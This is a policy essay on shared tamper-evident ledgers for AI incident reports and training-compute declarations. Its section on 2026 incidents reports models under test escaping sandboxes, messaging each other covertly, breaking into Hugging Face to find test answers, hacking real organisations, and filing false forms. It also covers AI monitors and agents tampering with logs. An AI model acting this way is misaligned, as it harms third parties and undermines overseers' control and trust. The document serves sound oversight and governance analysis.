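Google plans to extend this approach with Merkle Tree Certificates, which build logging into the certificate and are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. SecurityBrief US reports that Google will invite experienced log operators to help start the system.

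### Enforcement by rejection

A log contains only what people submit to it. The certificate logs are close to complete because an unlogged certificate is almost useless on a public website. An attacker who obtains a fake certificate must either log it, where the site's owner can find it, or leave it out, in which case most browsers will reject it.

The penalty is automatic, so no regulator has to investigate first. In December 2025, Ayer found 16 certificate authorities that had relied on logs some browsers did not yet accept. Visitors to the affected sites could get an error page.

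This gives browser makers a lot of power. Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list of logs, although Firefox's maker, Mozilla, can also disqualify a log on its own. Chrome's policy lets Google remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Google also runs logs, so it sets rules for its competitors. A, B and C would object if one of them held that position.

To copy this arrangement, AI developers would need someone who can refuse a training run or model before it becomes useful. A cloud company could refuse to start a large run until the developer shows a receipt for its compute declaration. This would not stop a developer that owns its data centres, but large customers or government buyers could refuse to use a model without a receipt. The receipt would show that the developer had made a declaration, but not that the declared figure was correct.

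Incident logging is harder to enforce. A browser receives the certificate and can detect missing receipts, but if B conceals an incident, others have nothing to inspect. An insurer could refuse to pay for any incident that B had not logged within, say, 72 hours. This would give B a reason to log expensive incidents, but not near misses or failures for which it never intended to make a claim.

### Public logs and private records

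Anyone can read a certificate log, and much of the checking depends on this. Google's monitor could identify Symantec's certificate as unauthorised because the name google.com was readable in the log. Publishing a certificate also reveals little about its owner, since a website already shows its certificate to every visitor. An incident report is more sensitive, and a declaration of A's next training run would reveal A's plans to B and C.

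The developers could log hashes of their documents and keep the documents private. A draft standard by Mih (2026) describes such a log, in which each entry is typically the hash of a signed record and the log does not interpret the entries. Witnesses could work as before, because consistency proofs consist only of hashes. Monitors could still check that no entry had changed or disappeared, but they could not judge whether an entry was the hash of a report or whether the report was false. An auditor or someone else with permission to read the documents would have to judge that.

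### Aegon: the same structure for AI content licences

*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for licences that allow AI companies to use web content. An AI company asks a central broker for a licence to use an article. The broker issues a signed token that states the terms, such as whether the company may train on the article, and adds the transaction to a Merkle tree. The publisher checks the token, delivers the article and records a hash of what it sent. The broker regularly publishes a signed tree head, and auditors can ask for an inclusion proof of any transaction.

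The broker is a trusted operator, like O. It issues the tokens, keeps the ledger and holds the signing key. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took it over could endanger all the records. They compare trusting the broker to trusting a certificate authority, but Certificate Transparency exists because that trust was sometimes misplaced. Their design includes inclusion proofs and tree heads but not consistency proofs or witnesses, so an auditor who sees only today's tree head cannot tell whether the broker has rewritten last month's entries.

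Aegon also has no equivalent of the browser. Publishers can turn away a company that has no token, but a company with one can copy the text into a separate training system without recording it. Aegon acknowledges that it cannot guarantee a complete record of how companies use content, and it relies on contracts to deal with violations. It sets performance targets, such as issuing most tokens in under 50 milliseconds, but leaves the measurements to a later paper.

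To discourage publishers from submitting false records, the broker would fetch the content behind 5 per cent of transactions itself and compare the hashes. If a publisher falsified 14 records, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that the broker checked at least one of them, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. This works because the broker can usually download the same article again, but O could not repeat A's training run in the same way.

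## The AI incidents of 2026: what a shared log would and would not have shown

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test at several companies reached real websites and computer systems they were supposed to stay out of. These incidents are a practical test of the log that A, B and C might share. For each one, four dates matter: when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer told the people affected, and when the public heard. A ledger can only timestamp entries, so it establishes one of these dates only if somebody makes an entry at that time.

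### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 10 July, when an agent shared Hugging Face login details with the other agents. By 11 July, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

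Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Strange activity inside OpenAI's network triggered an alert there on 19 July. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July.

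The date when OpenAI detected the problem is less clear. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI could therefore date its detection to late May, 19 July or 20 July, depending on how much understanding counts as detection.

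Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had yet disclosed the date of the attack. OpenAI added dated updates to its first report, much as members of a ledger would, including one on 28 July about four accounts on other services that the models had used during the incident.

### Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model was given a simulated target to hack and told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise.

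The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs and had found all three by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, though it reached only two of them at first. Neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic later reported a new count of four cases after scanning 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed further hacking by agents running on a Claude model. An oversight letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office describes the worst case, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

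### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, the Claude model Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating it might have information about a case, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

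Anthropic detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its account two days later. The tip had been in the website's records for 81 days, but the police had no reason to look for it.

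### Which dates a ledger would fix

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's hacking tests | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | From 10 July | From April | 18 July |
| Detection by the developer | Signs in late May, alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23–24 July | Late September |
| Report to those affected | By 21 July | 27 July | 7 October |
| Publication by the developer | 21 July | 30 July | 9 October |

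No log entry could have established the dates in the first row, because the developers did not yet know about the events. The dates would have come from server records and transcripts, as they did in reality.

A ledger could help establish the date of detection. If Anthropic had made an entry as soon as it found the police tip, the entry would prove that it knew by then, but not that nobody at Anthropic had known earlier. The ledger could also establish the date of the report, especially if the police signed an entry confirming receipt. Without their signature, the entry would show only that Anthropic claimed to have told them.

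A shared log would add little to the record of when an incident became public, since newspapers and web archives already show that date. Public databases may have only that date to use. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, lists one of Anthropic's hacking cases under 30 July, although Anthropic had found it by 24 July.

A log would therefore have been most useful between detection and publication. This period lasted two days for OpenAI (counting from its alert on 19 July), six for Anthropic's three hacking incidents and no more than about two weeks for the police tip. The gap between event and detection, when a ledger would have had no record of the incident, was usually much longer: nine days at OpenAI, about three months for the earliest hacking incident and more than two months for the tip.

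### Fingerprints of every test run

The developers could make log entries before they detect an incident. Anthropic was able to look back to April because it had kept transcripts of its test runs. If it had also put each transcript into a Merkle tree as the run finished and regularly sent the root to O, an outside investigator could have checked after the discovery that nobody had altered the transcripts since April.

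This would have made Anthropic's review easier to verify, since Anthropic was examining its own records, though nothing suggests that it changed any. The root would not have shown that six of the runs were attacks on real organisations, because an attack produces a hash like any other run. It also would not have revealed a run that Anthropic had left out of the tree, unless the investigator had a separate count of runs, such as one from a cloud company's bill.

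Even with a shared log, somebody has to read the transcripts. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had kept the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

### A warning that stayed inside OpenAI

The late-May sighting is the best argument for sharing reports, because one of Anthropic's incidents happened in June, according to the same letter. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in late May, and Anthropic had reviewed its tests as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic might have found the April incidents and prevented the one in June.

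That assumes a lot, because OpenAI's own leaders did not learn about the messages or see why they mattered, so an entry in a shared log might have been brief and easy to overlook. When OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face attack, an ordinary blog post was enough to prompt Anthropic to start its review within two days. A duty to report early signs would have helped in May, and the members could impose one with or without a ledger.

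Many similar events may be missing from every record. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. An empty log would not show whether a developer had no incidents or failed to find them.

The 90-day statement that A, B and C might borrow from passport authorities would not have solved this, because at the end of June Anthropic could have honestly signed that it knew of no such incidents. The statement would be more useful if it also included how many test runs the developer had reviewed and by what method, so that the others could judge how far to trust a report of no incidents.

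The people affected would not have filled many of the gaps either. Hugging Face noticed the attack but could not name the developer. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the police did not know they had received a false tip. A customer who loses files may be able to correct B's report, but many victims of these incidents would not have known that a report existed.

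### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. All three define which developers or models they cover partly by the amount of computation used in training.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
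| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state office that monitors incidents and enforces the Act |
| The EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

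A voluntary code of practice gives more exact deadlines for the EU duty. A developer that follows it sends a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the think tank published in September 2026. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

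- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

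Neither company reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so only the last kind could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but officials would also have had to find that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exclusion would not clearly apply, but officials could easily have decided that the other conditions were not met and no report was due.

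SB 53 would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner. The law's fifteen-day deadline, counted from the alert on 19 July, would have fallen on 3 August, and OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. A mandatory report might have given the state more detail. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

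The false police tip injured nobody and would probably fall below California's threshold too. If A, B and C want their log to include events like these, they will have to set a lower threshold in their own contract. The deadlines in that contract should probably run from the first sign of trouble. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, which gives a developer some reason to delay concluding that it has discovered an incident.

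Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for relying on compute thresholds. They argue that the risk from an AI agent depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it has and where people use it than on compute. They also want reporting to cover companies that deploy models, because the developer of a model that anyone can download often cannot see what goes wrong with it. A ledger with that coverage would have to admit many more members than three rival developers.

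### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This voluntary US guidance has a much lower threshold than California's. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The guidance also covers near misses.

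The Hugging Face attack easily fits this definition, and the unauthorised internet use in May probably does too. Hoefer applies the definition to another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model meant to practise on a copy of a US visa form found the real form when the copy failed to load, and it submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August.

Anthropic's hacking tests are harder to classify. The models were told to hack a target and that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Another developer might call them control incidents because the models attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. If A, B and C interpret the definition differently, their incident counts will not be comparable, even if the ledger is reliable.

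Near misses raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of recent tests that found various faults in how its closed environments were set up. Models had used some of these faults but had not compromised any outside system. A member could log each fault as a near miss, log them all as a single near miss, or decide that none was serious enough to log.

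The guidance has ten practices, ranging from technical controls to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, it also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and write reports on what went wrong. A developer could keep tamper-resistant logs without joining a ledger, for example by sending the root of its internal log to an outside witness every hour.

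Sending the root outside also helps guard against tampering by the AI agent itself. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An agent with that access might be able to change logs on the same machines, but it could not change a root that a witness already had. B would also need to keep its private key on a separate system that the agent can't access.

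CyberScoop reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. If the monitor misses an incident, no report reaches the log. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend independent outside auditors.

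### The White House demand and Singapore's pilot

The US government has also started to ask for reports directly. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm quickly. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this, to cover breaches and hacks as well as cases where a model crosses its limits by itself.

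If the government only wants to receive reports, it needs a secure inbox and its own database. A ledger is more useful if several agencies and companies need to hold the same record and do not want any one of them to control it. US officials have not settled how such sharing should work. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

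At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing AI incident reports. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents, and said that AI failures that trigger no existing duty can still hold useful lessons.

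This proposal does not specify a technology. A permissioned ledger could suit countries that do not want another country to hold the only copy of sensitive reports. But countries have to agree on common categories first, because if each means something different by "serious incident", a shared record will mostly reflect those differences.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents broke into, even though several jurisdictions already require reporting. In its brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers, and a ledger would help with some of them much more than others.

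| Recommendation | How a ledger would help |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Very little. It can hold the reports but cannot make anyone submit them. |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Very little, for the same reason. |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Somewhat. Investigators would have a fixed record to compare with the evidence. |
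| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | Very little. The agent would have to carry an identifier that it could not remove. |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | A good deal. Fingerprints would show whether the data had changed. |
| Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours | A good deal. A timestamp would prove that a report was early. |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Somewhat. Members could see an overdue plan and read the lessons. |

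The ledger's clearest use is in checking that records have been preserved. A rule might require B to keep transcripts of all its safety tests for five years. If B has put a fingerprint of each transcript on the ledger, an investigator in year four can tell whether a transcript is the original. If a transcript is missing, B will have to explain where it went.

A ledger can do little to attribute an attack without other tools. Hugging Face knew about its attacker for at least four days before OpenAI made the connection. An entry on a shared ledger would have given OpenAI no more information than Hugging Face's public announcement of 16 July, because neither would have identified the agent's owner.

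### Candid reports as evidence in court

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information is just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when.

A ledger makes the legal exposure worse. Suppose B's agent deletes a customer's files, and B's engineers log that they had known about the fault for a month and put off fixing it. B cannot delete the entry, and the timestamp rules out any claim that it learned of the fault later. The customer's lawyers could also seek the report from A or C, perhaps in a country where B does no business.

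B's lawyers would probably respond by making the entries short and vague. They might also advise engineers to investigate by telephone and write nothing down until they are sure. The log would then contain fewer of the early warnings that might have helped Anthropic before its June incident. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act similarly gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

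GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. For example, a law might bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, or it might reduce the penalty for a fault that the company disclosed within 72 hours. American aviation has had a similar arrangement for decades. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA system, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot filed within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name from the report and returns a time-stamped slip as proof of filing. A signed receipt from O could give B the same kind of proof.

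A, B and C cannot create this protection by themselves. They can agree in a contract not to use each other's reports in lawsuits, but the contract would not bind B's customers, a prosecutor or a foreign court. California exempts SB 53 reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and rivals but does not necessarily stop a court from ordering their disclosure. A safe harbour in one country might give little protection if a member in another country has a copy. B could reduce that risk by giving the others only a commitment until it has legal advice, but they would learn about the fault later.

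The customer could object that a safe harbour might let B escape responsibility by confessing quickly. Whether it would depends largely on whether the law protects only the report or also the facts behind it. If it protects only the report, the customer's lawyers can still demand the original transcripts and engineering records from B, and could use the fingerprints on the ledger to check whether B had altered them. They would lose B's own explanation of what went wrong, but they would not have had it anyway if fear of a lawsuit had kept B from writing it.

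## Compute declarations: recording the size of a training run

A compute declaration is easier to write than an incident report because a training run has a start and an end, its size is a single number, and no engineer has to admit a mistake. It exposes A, B and C to less legal risk but more competitive risk, since each can use the number to estimate how much a rival is spending and how ambitious its next model is.

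### What a declaration contains

Suppose A trains a model in a run that it calls A-18. When the run ends, A might record the following.

| Field | A's entry | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A, with A's signature | Anyone with A's public key |
| Run identifier | A-18 | Nobody, because A assigns it |
| Plan or result | Result | Members, who can look up the earlier plan |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | The cloud company or data-centre operator |
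| Hardware | 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second | The cloud company or the chip seller |
| Utilisation | 35% of peak speed | An auditor with the machines' logs |
| Total operations | 9.0 × 10²⁵ from model size, 8.2 × 10²⁵ from hardware | An auditor with the figures behind both estimates |

The plan and the result are separate entries because A can only estimate the total compute before training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a typical timeline. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has only a rough idea of the total. Small test runs narrow the estimate two to six weeks before the start. In the last two weeks before training, the developer commits its machines and can give a figure with high confidence. It knows the exact total only when training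 ends, usually two to six months after the start.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer give a first notice when it commits the machines, a fuller one after training and another once the model is final. On a ledger, the first notice would also make it harder for A to adjust the compute figure it reports later. If A planned a run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations and then reported 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under a legal threshold, an auditor would have a reason to ask what changed.

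### One run, two estimates

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the size of the model. A's model has 10¹² (one trillion) parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A trains it on 1.5 × 10¹³ (15 trillion) tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment, or six altogether:

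6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations

The second method uses the hardware. A runs 30,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, which is about the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish, so A measures what share of the peak they achieve, here 35 per cent:

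30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates with the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For A-18 this gives about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

### What the gap could mean

The two estimates for A-18 differ by about 10 per cent, which is too little to suggest anything wrong. If the chips had averaged 38.6 per cent of their peak speed, the estimates would match. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs.

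A larger gap could have several causes:

- **Parts of the model were idle.** Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the first formula should count only those. If A's trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, the correct estimate would be 9.0 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the figure above.
- **The chips used shorter numbers.** Chips can typically do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An auditor who assumed the wrong format would be out by a factor of two.
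- **The formula is too simple.** It leaves out some of the work of relating distant words to each other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a detailed calculation 4.06 × 10²⁵.
- **The declaration is incomplete.** If the hardware estimate is far too low, A may have done some of the training on machines it did not list. If it is far too high, A may have trained on more data than it declared, or used the machines for other work as well.

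Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the reporting rules. A smaller gap might justify only a request for the underlying figures.

Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence of honesty, because A supplies the inputs to both. If A declared half its parameters and half its chips, the estimates would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵, which agree as well as before, but both would be half the true figure. The ledger would prove that A declared these figures and by what date, which would help an auditor who later found the 15,000 undeclared chips.

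### Thresholds in the European Union and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A-18 is about nine times that size. Its developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of *Article 52* (European Commission) keeps the two-week deadline. The guidelines ask developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so A would have to notify the Commission before the run or in its first days. The notice should give the number of operations to two significant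 figures and explain how A estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

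Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Steptoe, it applies to large developers that have trained or are training a model above that threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, lists transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection as the law's main requirements, but does not list notice of each run's size.

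On the figures so far, A-18 falls just below California's threshold. But Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20 per cent of the computing budget for its R1 model on such later training. If A did the same, the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁵ / 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. A therefore needs to add a new entry to its declaration, with an identifier linking it to A-18, whenever later training adds substantially to the total.

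### What to count

Even with perfect records, A and B could declare different totals for identical work. Suppose A has an older trillion-parameter model generate 10¹³ tokens of synthetic text, then keeps the best tenth for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, A must count all of them, including those used to generate the discarded text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Counting them raises A's total from 9.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

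Erben and colleagues would leave this work out. They argue that a developer can store such text and use it to train other models, so producing it is more like preparing a dataset than training. They also want the same rule to apply to companies that write their own text and companies that buy it.

The guidelines exclude from the compute total tests of the finished model and failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. They also exclude the training of a larger "teacher" model whose answers a smaller model learns to imitate. A rival could therefore declare a small total for a model that owes much of its ability to a very large one. A, B and C could add a field for the teacher's run identifier, which would show the link between the two models without changing the legal total.

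The value of recording the total is also disputed. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and a model can do better on hard questions if it computes for longer before answering. The size of the training run reflects neither of these gains. Erben and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect guide but defend it as the best measure available before training. They also think the EU threshold covers too many models and recommend raising it to 10²⁶. For the ledger, the threshold matters less than having one counting rule in the contract.

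### Bills, power meters and chip counts

Outside records could reduce the uncertainty about A-18, and some belong to companies that gain nothing from helping A understate its total.

| Record | What it could show about A-18 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | 64.8 million chip-hours | How hard the chips worked, and any training at other companies |
| Power meter | About 65 million kilowatt-hours, if each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt | Whether the chips were training a model or answering customers |
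| Chip sales | That A's supplier has at least 30,000 suitable chips | What anyone used them for |
| Test scores | Whether the model is unusually good for its declared size | Whether A cheated or found a better method |

The cloud bill is probably the most useful of these. A could have done at most 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 64.8 million chip-hours, with those machines running at full speed. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at between 20 and 60 per cent, which would give a range from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. That range includes California's threshold, so an auditor would still need A's logs to tell whether the run exceeded it.

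A cloud company often knows more than it puts on the bill, including how many chips it connected for a customer and how much data passed between them. Both help distinguish a large training run from other work. European regulators would find it hard to obtain this information by law, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. On the ledger, the cloud company could sign its own entry next to A's, giving the chip-hours and dates.

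The cloud company's entry would be weaker evidence if A and the cloud company belonged to the same group. A could also divide the work among several cloud companies. Each would then sign an accurate entry for its own part, but none would know the total. If A owns its data centres, the auditor would have to start with the power company and the chip seller.

### Runs that nobody declares

The methods so far test only declarations that exist. If A never declares run A-19, the ledger has no entry to test. Numbering the runs in order does not expose the omission, because A can give the number A-19 to the next run it declares.

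Finding such a run means starting with the computers, and Erben and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Cloud companies could identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks must identify their customers. Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images.

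If the cut-off for such a map is too high, the map will leave out clusters that can complete very large training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A's 30,000 chips have a combined peak of 3 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of that, but they can complete a run nine times the EU threshold in 90 days.

Members could also check the ledger against cloud records. Suppose A's cloud companies report 200 million chip-hours for the spring, and A has declared only A-18, which used 65 million. The remaining 135 million might have gone to experiments and answering customers' questions, or to two more runs the size of A-18. A would have to explain the difference to an auditor, who would need access to A's systems to check the explanation.

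An employee might expose a hidden run more easily than any of these methods could. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Members' contracts could require them to tell their staff how to reach the auditor.

### Proving how a model was trained

A stronger approach would have the machines produce evidence about training as it happens. Repeating the run is not an option because it would take as much compute as the original, and the same code and data can produce different parameters each time.

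Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a working prototype called AICert. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, and works in stages:

1. As the server starts, the module records hashes of its basic software, so that later changes to that software are detectable.
2. The system records hashes of the training code and data.
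3. When training ends, it records a hash of the finished parameters.
4. The module signs a certificate that ties these hashes together.

Someone who has the data and the finished model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the certificate. The certificate also covers the amount of computation, so it could support a figure like A's.

When AICert appeared in July 2024, it worked only for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Aguirre and Millet wrote that supporting training from scratch would need further development. AICert also required publicly available data and chips on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. It was far from able to certify 30,000 chips in a developer's own data centre.

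In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious system in which the chips themselves would log their activity, and regulators would inspect the logs and track who owns the chips. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be very effective against false and missing declarations. But in 2025 they wrote that the technology did not yet exist and that a full version would need cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

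*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) lists several tools for proving that a computer ran a particular program. One is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can run a program in secret and sign a statement of what it ran. Another is a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct, which others can check with much less work than repeating the computation. Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would be very demanding to prove. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and blockchain-related technologies are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

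Like a ledger, these tools cannot establish whether the data they receive are true. Allen and colleagues point out that the tools can prove only where the data came from. They could show that a figure of 64.8 million chip-hours came from A's cloud company, but not that the company measured correctly or that A had no other supplier. A certificate for A-18 also contains no information about A-19 if A trained that model on machines outside the system.

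### Hiding the figure from rivals

A may be willing to fix its figure on the record long before it is willing to show it to B and C. Recording only a hash of the figure would not keep it secret, because B could try every possible value. The Commission asks for two significant figures, and a large run might fall between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. There are 90 possible values from 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴, and 90 in each of the next two powers of ten, for a total of 270. B can hash all 270 and see which one matches A's entry.

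Adding more fields to the hash helps very little. If B also had to guess the start date among 365 days and the chip among 20 models, it would face 270 × 365 × 20 = 1,971,000 combinations. The computer in the earlier puzzle example, which tried 10.7 million numbers in 54 seconds, could try them all in about ten seconds.

A therefore needs a commitment, which mixes a long random number, *r*, into the hash. If *r* has 256 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r* for each of the 270 figures, far too many to try. A later opens the commitment by revealing the figure and *r*.

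A needs a new *r* for every entry. If it used the same one for A-17 and A-18 and then opened A-17, B would know *r* and could find the figure for A-18 in 270 tries. A must also keep *r* safe, because without it even A cannot open the commitment. The contract should treat a lost *r* as a failure to declare, because otherwise a member with an embarrassing figure might lose it on purpose.

### Who could open the commitment

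At first only A can open the commitment, and can do so for one reader at a time. It could send the figure and *r* to the auditor, who would check them against the ledger and sign an entry confirming the match. B and C would learn that the auditor had seen the figure, but not what it was. The auditor could then prove the figure to anyone else, so its contract would have to forbid it from doing so.

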